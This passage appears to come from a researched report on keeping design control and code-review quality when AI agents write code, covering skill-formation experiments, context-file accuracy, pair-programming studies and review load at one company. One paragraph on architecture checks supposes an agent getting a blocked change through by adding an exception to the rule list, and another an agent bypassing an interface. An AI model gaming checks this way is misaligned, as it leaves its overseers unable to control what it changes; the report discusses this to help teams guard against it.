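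A team can repair cognitive debt by having developers explain to each other code they didn't write, or by having an agent rebuild a feature with a different design so that people have to think it through again. Lost intent is harder to recover. The shop's lead could record the reason for separate refund entries in two minutes on the day of the decision, but might not be able to reconstruct it two years later.

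Storey reports that some practitioners doubt any of this is worth the trouble, because a team only needs to know what to change next and can work out the rest when necessary. Others point out that managers have always relied on people whose work they didn't fully understand, but those managers could go back and ask. The programmer who chose whole cents would probably remember why, while an agent starts its next session without the reason unless somebody has saved it. Storey's essay draws on teaching experience and other people's research and doesn't measure either kind of debt, so how much a team can tolerate remains an open question.

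### Whether a lead can stay competent to judge

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory from blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. They argue that AI can make software better or worse, and that the team determines which through its expertise and how it organizes review. The material is opinion, so the theory still needs testing. If it is right, software quality depends heavily on whether people who work with assistants keep their expertise.

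Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied part of this question in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

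The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, although the paper prints 17%. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and supported the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). It was largest on questions about finding faults in code, perhaps because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, though four people without it and nobody with it ran out of time on the second task.

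How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| It answered a few questions, then took over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly debugged or checked the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
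| It answered only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| It wrote code and explained it in the same answer | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote code, then answered questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The highest score comes from two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. Still, asking conceptual questions took only two and a half minutes longer than having the assistant write everything. If the difference in scores is real, a lead could stay informed this way with little extra time.

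The experiment measured how much people learned about something new, so it can't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know. But more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and people without the assistant scored higher on average at every level of experience. Using an agent won't make the shop's lead forget ten years of payment systems. But the lead may learn less about the new refund service if an agent builds it, and after a few years most of the shop's services may have been built that way.

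A chat assistant from 2024 still left people with plenty to do, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to have a larger effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built better games in less time, but did much worse on twelve questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent group did little better at this, even though it started from more complete games.

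Students who knew more about web programming built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, they built games about as good as everyone else's, although they still understood the code better. This would be a problem for a company choosing its next lead, because the quality of someone's finished work would no longer show how well they understood it.

Both experiments tested people on the same day, after a small task. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI, but that their later ability without it stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. Nobody has measured this across whole companies. Usage records cover enough people, but they don't show whether anyone is learning.

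### Four ways to keep the design

A lead can learn about a design most easily before the code exists. Several software architects in the focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) stressed the need for a detailed specification before agents start writing. *Context Before Code* (2026), an account of building two systems with AI, reports that vague prompts often produced code that was correct piece by piece but left gaps in the structure.

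For the refund feature, a one-page plan might be enough, specifying that refunds are separate entries, that amounts are in whole cents, that the existing function calculates what is still refundable, and that the agent must ask before adding a library. That plan would have prevented all three accidents in the earlier example, but it is easy to write with hindsight, and a real plan would miss something. If the lead asks the agent to write the plan, the lead is again a superior approving a recommendation, but this is still an improvement because there is one page to read and no code to reverse. Requiring the agent to list the designs it rejected also helps, since the lead might not have thought of them.

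Plans cover one piece of work, but teams need some decisions to last longer. An architecture decision record is a short note of what the team decided, why, and what it rejected. These records now also carry decisions from one agent session to the next. One member of the focus group said that agents have "a memory of a one-day fly" or none at all, so the records help keep the architecture stable. Many teams put standing instructions in a context file, which the agent loads at the start of every session.

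Such a file helps only if it is accurate. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. Statements about where to find things had an estimated error rate of 2.2%. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 were already false when developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed false. One rule prohibited the use of a library in business code that already used it in 107 places.

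An agent working on that project gets one instruction and 107 counterexamples, and Ghimire and Damian leave the question of which it would follow to future experiments. Several of the false rules described a design the team was moving toward. The researchers suggest marking these rules as goals and listing the current exceptions. That takes a few more lines and would give a new colleague the same information as the agent.

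Fixed interfaces reduce the number of decisions the lead has to know about. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) applies information hiding, an idea David Parnas published in 1972. Each part of a program hides certain design decisions from the other parts, which can reach it only through an agreed set of requests. If the shop's reports can get refund amounts only through requests to the payment service, the service can store them in dollars or cents, and the lead can change the format later without touching the reports. The lead has to get the requests right and can leave much of the rest to the agent.

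This is probably the best use of a lead's limited hours, but some design rules apply across several parts. *Context Before Code* reports that access control and the separation of customers' data needed systematic auditing and enforcement by hand. Generated code also doesn't automatically respect an interface. An agent building a report may bypass the interface and read the payment table directly if that is easier, and the report will still show the right numbers.

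An automated architecture check can catch that. This program runs on every pull request and blocks any change that breaks a stated rule, such as "only the payment service may read the payment table." For the most important rule, the shop could also set the database to refuse all edits to existing payment records. Ghimire and Damian recommend automated checks for rules that matter, and cite an earlier study of a project where, before each release, developers fixed the violations that a check had found.

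New violations seem to be rare with or without an agent's help, at least for rules simple enough to check. Of 7,480 changes to code covered by the rules, only 14 added a confirmed violation. Agents had helped with five of the 14. The rate was 0.29% for agent-assisted changes and 0.16% for the others, but 14 cases are too few to show whether agents add violations more often.

Many rules aren't that simple. About half of the sentences in which Ghimire and Damian found a rule were impossible to check, often because they named parts of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. When the researchers rechecked 40 rules that had passed, they found that their program had missed violations of five. No check would have stopped the agent from adding a library that resends refunds, unless the lead had already thought to require approval for new libraries.

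The lead also has to control the checks. An agent with permission to edit the list of rules can get a blocked change through by adding an exception, and that one line is easy to miss in a large pull request. The shop can prevent this by requiring the lead's approval for any change to the list, which should be short enough for the lead to read each time it changes.

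## Pair programming and who decides at the keyboard

Plans and automated checks let a lead influence the design before and after an agent writes the code. In pair programming, two people sit at one computer and settle the design as they write. The practice became well known through Extreme Programming, a method from the late 1990s that requires pairs to write all production code.

In pair programming, as usually described, the driver has the keyboard and writes the code, while the navigator watches for mistakes and thinks further ahead. O'Reilly's *Pair Programming* says the navigator should catch both tactical defects, such as typos and calls to the wrong function, and strategic ones, where the driver's design won't achieve its purpose. A navigator at the online shop might point out a missing minus sign in a refund, or ask what the payment service will do if the bank never responds.

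A lead engineer would like pair programming with an assistant if it let them catch errors and protect the design just by watching the assistant type. For that to work, having a partner watch has to improve the code and give that partner real influence over it.

### What a second programmer adds

The best-known evidence comes from *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000). In the study, 13 final-year students at the University of Utah worked alone and 28 worked in pairs, with a similar mix of grades in both groups. The students wrote four programs over six weeks. The pairs' programs passed between 86% and 94% of the tests, compared with 70% to 78% for students working alone. Pairs used 60% more working hours in total on the first program, but the extra later fell to as little as 15%. With 15% more hours, a job that takes one person ten hours would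 take a pair five and three-quarter hours each.

All 28 had expressed an interest in pairing, which may have made them keener, and two of the paper's authors had helped to create Extreme Programming. For a larger study, *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007) hired 295 professional Java consultants for a day each, 99 to work alone and 196 in pairs. The consultants changed a program that runs a coffee machine, some working on an easier version and others on a harder one. Pairs needed 84% more working time in total to solve the tasks correctly and were not significantly more likely to get them right overall. On the harder version, however, their proportion of correct solutions was 48% higher.

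The results also depended heavily on experience. In the table below, the changes with a partner come from Arisholm's *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, and the scores for people working alone come from *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009).

| Programmers | Version | Correct solutions when alone | Change in correct solutions with a partner | Change in time taken |
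|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Easier | 63% | +32% | +4% |
| Junior | Harder | 34% | +149% | +6% |
| Intermediate | Easier | 87% | −29% | −39% |
| Intermediate | Harder | 41% | +92% | −16% |
| Senior | Easier | 86% | −13% | −23% |
| Senior | Harder | 81% | −2% | +8% |

The changes are relative, so a rise of 149% takes junior pairs from 34% to about 85%, slightly above a senior working alone. The researchers compared roughly a dozen junior pairs with 15 individuals who had done the tasks about three years earlier, and used a shared first task to adjust for differences in skill. Two seniors did no better than one on the harder version and used more than twice the working time.

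Design experts preferred the harder version. It spreads decisions over many small parts, which makes the program easier to change but harder for an inexperienced programmer to follow. A lead who insists on such a design may have to give more help to the people who work on it.

Hannay and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the consultants' experiment, pooled 18 experiments on pairing. On average, pairs' work was better than individuals' by 0.33 standard deviations, which they count as a small effect. But there were signs of publication bias. If every study were published, the small ones should scatter evenly around the average, but those with poor results for pairs seemed to be missing and may never have been published. One version of a correction for this adds six imaginary studies to fill the gap, which reduces the effect to 0.07, close to nothing. With another version, no gap appears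 and the effect stays at 0.33. The researchers recommend pairing for complex tasks when correctness matters, or for simple ones when time is short, and don't think a general verdict would mean much.

How much effort pairing takes compared with working alone also depends on what the solo programmers have to do. In two of the 18 experiments, they also had to inspect code, and the pairs needed less total effort. But pairs can rely on each other too much. Vanhanen and Lassenius had three teams of pairs and two teams of solo programmers carry out the same 400-hour project. The pairs wrote code with fewer defects, but they tested the finished system less carefully and delivered it with more defects.

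### What navigators actually do

A pair can outperform an individual without dividing the work as the textbooks describe. For their 2007 paper *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt watched professional pairs at two start-ups for about 40 hours. The programmers described themselves as drivers and navigators, but Chong and Hurlbutt found no consistent division of labour apart from the typing. Partners moved together between small details and larger questions, and in evenly matched pairs the driver raised the larger questions about as often as the navigator.

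Bryant, Romero and du Boulay, in *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, tested the same idea by transcribing 24 one-hour sessions with experienced pairs and sorting 14,886 sentences by level of detail. Only about 2% of the sentences concerned spelling or syntax, and drivers spoke nearly half of those. Navigators were no more likely than drivers to talk about the business problem or the structure of the program. Leaving aside the many sentences that fitted no level, both partners talked most about whole blocks of code.

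This suggests that catching errors isn't the navigator's separate job, though it doesn't show that navigators miss errors. A navigator who asks what happens when the bank doesn't answer may catch a serious fault, even if Bryant and colleagues would classify the question as talk about blocks of code. They propose that the partners work as a "tag team", in which the navigator keeps up with the code to take over when the driver is overloaded. Some of the benefit of pairing may come simply from talking. Bryant and colleagues mention reports of programmers who were helped by explaining a problem to a cardboard cut-out of an admired expert.

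Chong and Hurlbutt found that control of the keyboard also influenced who made the decisions. In one session, a programmer who was debugging wanted to jump to the next breakpoint, but the partner with the keyboard said no and continued line by line. Pairs usually talked until they agreed. On minor matters, however, the partner at the keyboard sometimes typed the version they preferred, and undoing it then took more effort than accepting it.

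Expertise had a stronger effect. Whoever knew more about the task led the discussion, whether or not they had the keyboard. At one of the companies, a senior programmer who had already tried out a task dictated the code almost keystroke by keystroke while a newer colleague typed. Programmers who knew much less than their partner tended to go quiet to avoid slowing the work down, although new employees asked questions freely in their first week.

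The other company gave each partner a keyboard, and one pair switched control three times in two and a half minutes. This seemed to keep both partners involved. When the team briefly tried one keyboard per pair, a programmer described being without one as "Okay! You do the work! I am drinking coffee right now!"

### Pairs of one person and one assistant

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave 19 students 45 minutes to write missing functions for a password manager. Twelve worked in pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot while thinking aloud. The researchers counted the episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. The pairs had 35 per session and the Copilot users had 18.

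Most episodes ended successfully for both human pairs and Copilot users, but Copilot users were more than twice as likely to accept an answer on trust, without fully understanding it. The human pairs got sidetracked in about one episode in eight, which hardly ever happened with Copilot. Copilot also reminded people of steps they might have forgotten, such as saving changes to the database.

That version of Copilot mainly suggested code as people typed, so they couldn't easily ask it a quick question. Current assistants can answer questions, which might remove much of the difference in the number of episodes. Accepting code on trust is probably a bigger problem now, because one answer can contain a whole feature. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), a study of 76 developers, those with AI felt a tension between productivity and comprehension.

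The students who used an agent in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues were almost pure navigators, since they mostly wrote requests and decided whether to accept the edits. Those who approved changes file by file scored 78% on the questions about their own code, compared with 66% for those who accepted everything with one click and 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. Only seven students approved file by file, and they already knew more about web programming. Even so, they scored below the average for the students who had to write code with the chatbot's help. Reviewing edits carefully seems better than accepting them carelessly, but it may not replace writing code.

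A larger experiment separated giving directions from judging the results. In the study by Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, GPT-5 always wrote the code, which had to draw an animal that matched a reference picture. In each round, an instructor said what to change, and a selector chose between the new drawing and the previous one. Either role could go to a person or to GPT-5. Other people then rated how closely the drawings matched the picture. These are the approximate average ratings for the last three of 15 rounds:

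| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.7 |
| Person | AI | 2.9 |
| AI | Person | 2.3 |
| AI | AI | 1.7 |

The difference between the top two rows could be due to chance, so the people who gave instructions lost little or nothing by leaving the selection to AI. A human selector improved an AI instructor's results, but not to the level of a human instructor's. People wrote instructions that averaged 18 words, telling the AI what to fix next. GPT-5 wrote instructions that averaged 755 words and described the picture in detail, but limiting its instructions to 30 words didn't help.

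Drawing a penguin is very different from designing a payment service, and these models are now old. When Claude Opus 4.5 filled both roles, its rating of 2.25 was closer to the human result than GPT-5's, so newer models may now match that result. But the AI instructor could see exactly what the drawing should look like, whereas an agent at the shop has to infer what the owners want from a one-line request. If a lead has time for only one of the two roles, this experiment favors giving directions over choosing between finished versions.

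### A driver that never needs a break

Chong and Hurlbutt saw human pairs write in short bursts and pause to talk when they finished something or ran into a problem. Much of the design discussion took place in those pauses. An agent, however, can choose a format for refund amounts, add a library and write a duplicate function before the lead has finished reading the first file. Politeness between colleagues mostly limits the driver's advantage to small decisions, but an agent's advantage extends to everything the request left open.

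The agent also has no reason to give up the keyboard. *Collaboration in Pair Programming* describes an earlier study in which the driver usually started a switch, by offering the keyboard to the partner. An agent doesn't get tired, so a lead who waits for a turn won't get one. A lead who doesn't expect a turn also has less reason to keep up with the code, and staying attentive while watching is already difficult.

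Two human programmers working as a pair put pressure on each other. One student in the Utah experiment read every line their partner typed, feeling that any defect would be their own fault. An assistant bears no blame, and it will usually carry out a mediocre request without objecting. If the lead remembers to ask for objections before it starts, it may well produce good ones.

Here too, leads protect their design authority mainly by knowing the system. A lead who understands the payment service can direct an agent much as the senior programmer directed the colleague who was typing. Like the quiet partner, a lead who doesn't understand it neither writes the code nor has much to say about it.

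### When to write, watch and switch

It makes sense for the lead to write code where a few lines settle much of the design. For refunds, those lines might define the format of a refund entry and the requests that other programs may send to the payment service, and test that two simultaneous refunds can't add up to more than the original payment. The lead could write them in an hour or two and leave the rest to the agent. Writing code is also worthwhile when the lead needs to learn an unfamiliar service, even though the agent would finish sooner.

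Watching an agent do routine work is a poor use of the lead's time. Even enthusiastic pair programmers told Williams and colleagues that they sometimes split up for simple coding, and most of them reviewed the result thoroughly before adding it to the project. The lead can likewise leave the refund button to the agent and review the result. Live watching is more useful when each step depends on the last, such as when tracing the double refunds or trying out an uncertain design. In those cases, the agent should work in short steps and stop before any choice that would be hard to reverse. At each stop, the lead can decide what happens next as well as approve the work so far.

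Switching roles probably helps too, but the evidence comes from watching human pairs, and none of these experiments tested it with an agent. A lead who plans to take a turn should do it early. Programmers who joined a task on its second or third day told Chong and Hurlbutt it was hard to contribute, and a lead who takes over after an agent has written 3,000 lines would have the same trouble.

Chong and Hurlbutt suggest ping-pong pairing to make switches regular. One partner writes a test, the other writes code that passes it, and then they swap. A lead could write a test for a partial refund, let the agent make it pass, read the new code and write the next test. This would slow the agent down a lot, so it is worth doing for code that moves customers' money but not for the support screen.

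## What code review catches and how much of it people can do

A lead who didn't write the code or watch an agent write it can still read it before the team merges it. The protection this gives depends on what reviewers tend to notice and how many changes they have time to read. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what reviewers notice, but detailed figures on how they cope when AI writes most of the code appeared only in 2026.

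### From inspection meetings to pull requests

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal procedure called code inspection. Reviewers studied the code on their own and then met to go through it line by line. Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) report in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that few companies adopted it because developers and organizations complained about the time and cost.

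Most reviewers now work separately, whenever they have time, and leave comments in a shared tool. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this shift at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used CodeFlow, a tool that works much like pull requests. Reviewing without a meeting saves a lot of time, but a reviewer can now approve a code change without showing anyone that they have read it.

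### What reviewers find

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covers nine reviews that Mäntylä sat in on at an engineering software company and 23 student reviews. The professionals found 388 defects and the students 371. Functional defects, which can make a program fail when it runs, made up about 20% of the professionals' findings and 13% of the students'. More than 70% in each group were maintainability defects, which make code harder to understand or change. The rest were false alarms.

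In the online shop, a functional defect allowed two refunds that together exceeded the payment. The second function for calculating how much is still refundable was a maintainability defect until the shop changed its policy and the two functions began to disagree. Maintainability defects cost money even when nothing fails. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment in which programmers worked on two versions of a system that did the same things. Adding features took 28% longer in the version with the worse structure, and fixing errors took 36% longer.

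The professionals also found more design problems than the students, even though their company had reviewed the designs before anyone wrote the code. So code review gives a lead a second chance to protect the design, although changing it by then takes more work.

All the professional reviews took place at one company, and developers had tested their code before review, which would have removed many functional defects. But the proportions may be typical. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes made to code under review in two projects and found the same ratio of about three maintainability problems to one functional problem.

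Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and 44% of each group gave finding defects as their main reason for code review. They also sorted 570 review comments. Only 14% were about defects, mostly small errors of logic, and just six comments raised a high-level defect. Another 29% suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused parts. Counting comments understates the value of finding defects, since one comment about double refunds may be worth fifty about variable names. Still, a company that relies on review mainly to stop serious faults is probably expecting too much of it.

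Bacchelli and Bird think this is because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of those asked, 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. A lead who no longer knows the payment service well will therefore review it slowly and is more likely to comment on its formatting than on its design.

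Review also spreads knowledge through a team. One manager in the survey used it to prepare "backup developers" for code that only one or two people knew well. The company gets that benefit only if a person reviews the code.

### Review, later defects and reading speed

Teams that review more thoroughly also seem to release fewer defects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) examined three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured coverage (the proportion of changes reviewed) and participation (how involved the reviewers were). Low coverage was associated with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. These are correlations, and a neglected component might have poor reviews and poor code without one causing the other. Still, teams have reason to worry about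 approvals from people who took little part in the review.

Careful code review is slow. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. They found that a speed of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, and that developers reviewing at that speed caught more than half of the defects in their code. An industry case study published by CMCrossroads recommends a higher limit of 500 lines an hour. It also found that reviewers became less effective as they had more code to read, and recommends about 200 lines per review and never more than 400.

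At 200 lines an hour, a lead with eight hours a week for review can read 1,600 lines, an amount an agent can write in an afternoon.

### One company's reviewers after AI doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could use commercial AI coding tools without a spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

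The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. The main estimate in He et al. is 46%, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Whatever the cause, reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests.

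The whole company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals, without a comment, stayed at about 50%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

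These percentages look different once the growth in volume is included. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had 310 in April 2026, which gives approximately these numbers:

| Review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| An AI tool reviewed it, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

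People at the company commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold.

Reading speed helps explain why comments didn't keep up. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, reading one colleague's output would have taken each developer about six hours a week at first and more than 14 by the end, well above the six to ten hours typical in Newman and colleagues' survey. The real requirement is lower because some changed lines, such as deletions or generated files, need only a glance. But developers couldn't plausibly read fast enough to make up for output that has more than doubled.

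The wait for careful review also got longer. He and his colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests with a substantive review went from first commit, or saved change, to merge. It rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, this time peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

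This is one company with generous budgets and many new projects. He and colleagues think its output gains are closer to an upper limit than an average. Its reviewers may also have had more additional code to review than most. A company where AI raises output by a fifth could perhaps keep up by asking a few more people to review.

### What reverts and follow-up fixes can't show

This doesn't seem to have led to a sudden rise in faulty code at the company. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts per developer increased by an estimated 1.4 times with AI use, but pull requests of all kinds increased by 1.8 times.

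He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair what AI had written. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than after merging their other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier overall. After adjusting for that, the researchers found no clear difference in bug fixes.

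These measures might pick up few of the shop's own faults. When the payment service sends refunds twice, the team will probably correct the code that resends them and keep the refund feature, so there is no revert to count. If the engineer on call makes the correction, the follow-up test misses it too, because it counts only fixes by the original author. The test also stops after 14 days, and it may be months before two support workers click a refund in the same second and expose the fault. The dollar amounts that should have been in cents might lead to fixes in three reports, all in other repositories.

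Maintainability defects are even less likely to show up in the revert rate, because a team rarely reverts code that works. Yet they make up about three-quarters of what reviewers find. A company could lose most of the benefit of human review without any change in its revert rate, and notice only a year or two later, when every new feature took longer to build.

The rise in bug fixes at the company could be a warning. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer as before, a larger rise than for pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones. They conclude only that AI caused no sudden drop in quality, and that it may still have had harmful effects they couldn't measure.

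### How good an automated reviewer would have to be

Automated review grew much more than human review shrank, so it might have made up the loss. A rough calculation shows how good it would have to be. It uses the company's percentages and these assumptions:

- Defects are spread evenly across pull requests, whoever reviews them.
- A substantive review catches half of the defects in a pull request.
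- A silent approval catches none.
- The automated reviewer catches the same share of defects, *a*, in every pull request it reads, and this share hasn't changed since early 2025.
- The automated reviewer errs independently, so it is equally likely to catch a defect that people miss and one that they find.
- Whether a person comments on a pull request has no bearing on whether the automated reviewer reads it.

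Out of 1,000 defects in early 2025, people would have caught half of the 390 in pull requests they commented on, leaving 805. In April 2026, they would have caught half of 210, leaving 895. The automated reviewer has to make up the difference of 90. The same share of defects gets through in both periods if

(1 − 0.39 × 0.5)(1 − 0.19*a*) = (1 − 0.21 × 0.5)(1 − 0.84*a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.15. An automated reviewer that catches 15% of defects would be enough, with about 782 of the 1,000 getting through in each period. If it caught 30%, the number would fall from 759 to 669, so the company's review would have improved.

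The result depends on how good the human reviews were. Catching half of defects is close to what Kemerer and Paulk found for careful reading, and Mäntylä and Lassenius quote an often-cited estimate that reviews catch 60%. But at this company, a review with a single remark about a variable name also counts as substantive. If these reviews caught only 30% of defects, the automated reviewer would need to catch 9%.

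Other assumptions probably make the task look easier than it is. Some people who approve silently have read the code and found nothing to say. If silent approvals used to catch 10% of defects and now catch none, because reviewers have less time or attention for each review, the required share rises to 23%. It also rises if the automated reviewer tends to find the same faults as people.

These figures give the share of defects that get through review, but customers are affected by the total number. With 3.1 times as many pull requests and the same number of defects in each, the company would release 3.1 times as many defects, even if review caught the same share as before. To keep the total from rising, the automated reviewer would have to catch about 90% of defects. That standard is strict, since customers also get more features, but a payment service can't justify twice as many wrong refunds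 by saying that it now does more.

The calculation also leaves out some of what people contribute when they review. An automated reviewer could catch defects as well as people do without anyone on the team learning how refunds work. It also can't enforce a design rule that the lead has never written down.

### Agents' pull requests in open source

Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so researchers can check whether people treat agents' work differently. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by agents, and the remaining 16% had some recorded human involvement.

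Duma and colleagues could count only reviews that left a comment. They could not distinguish a maintainer who read the code carefully and merged it without commenting from one who did not review it. By the same standard, about 21% of pull requests in April 2026 at the company He and colleagues studied would count as reviewed by a person, although people approved many more.

People seem about as likely to review an AI-written pull request as a comparable one written by a person. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects, and found recorded human involvement in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. A study by He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that people were about equally likely to review both. The decline in human review at that company therefore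 seems to come from the volume of work and the process for handling it. If so, a rule that people must review everything an agent writes would be hard to keep for long without more reviewers or fewer changes.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The commenter may have read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, or may only have seen a red warning and told the agent to deal with it. Duma and colleagues also count remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. The 16% is therefore a poor measure of how often someone judged the code, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

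### Why more code hasn't meant as many more releases

If people remain necessary at some stages, faster coding should increase finished software by less than it increases code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier, and added up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

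With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program that users install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing human work. If code and human effort count equally at one stage in a model of this kind, doubling the code without adding human effort would raise that stage's output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

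The human stages include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and judging whether it is ready, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the delay each one causes. The small increase in releases also doesn't prove that most of the extra code was wasted, since one release can contain ten improvements or a hundred. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. Their data leave out most software that companies build for business customers or for themselves, such as the shop's payment service.

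The company in He and colleagues' study doubled its merged pull requests, partly because it merged more of them without human review. The study had no release records, so it couldn't measure how much of the extra work reached customers.

### Choosing what people read

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as coding capacity. Companies would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They would also decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. If a team doesn't make these decisions, they fall to whichever reviewer has the most changes waiting.

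The shop's lead could reserve human review for code that moves money or shapes the design, and use automated review alone for the support-screen button. Each change that needs human review should be small enough to read in one sitting and go to someone who knows that code. An agent can split a 1,500-line feature into five or six changes, which is tedious for a human author.

The lead also needs to know what the automated reviewer misses. One way to find out is to pick a few merged changes at random each week from those no person reviewed and read them slowly. Four changes of about 60 lines each would take a little over an hour. After ten weeks, the lead would have read forty changes, too few for a precise error rate but enough to notice if one in five had a serious problem.

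## Why reviewers stop looking closely

Reading a random sample of merged changes tells the lead something only if the fortieth change gets as much attention as the first. Psychologists have studied fading attention since the 1940s, mostly in radar operators, pilots, baggage screeners and radiologists. They have found four causes that could also affect people who review an agent's code:

- the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare events as a person keeps watching for them
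- the low-prevalence effect, a rise in the share of targets that people miss when targets are rare
- complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it usually works
- automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking.

Reviewers can stop looking closely because they are tired or because they haven't seen a serious fault in months. A break helps only with tiredness, so a team has to know which cause it is dealing with.

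### Watching a display and reading code

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the results in 1948. *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the test Mackworth used. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, and participants had to report whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

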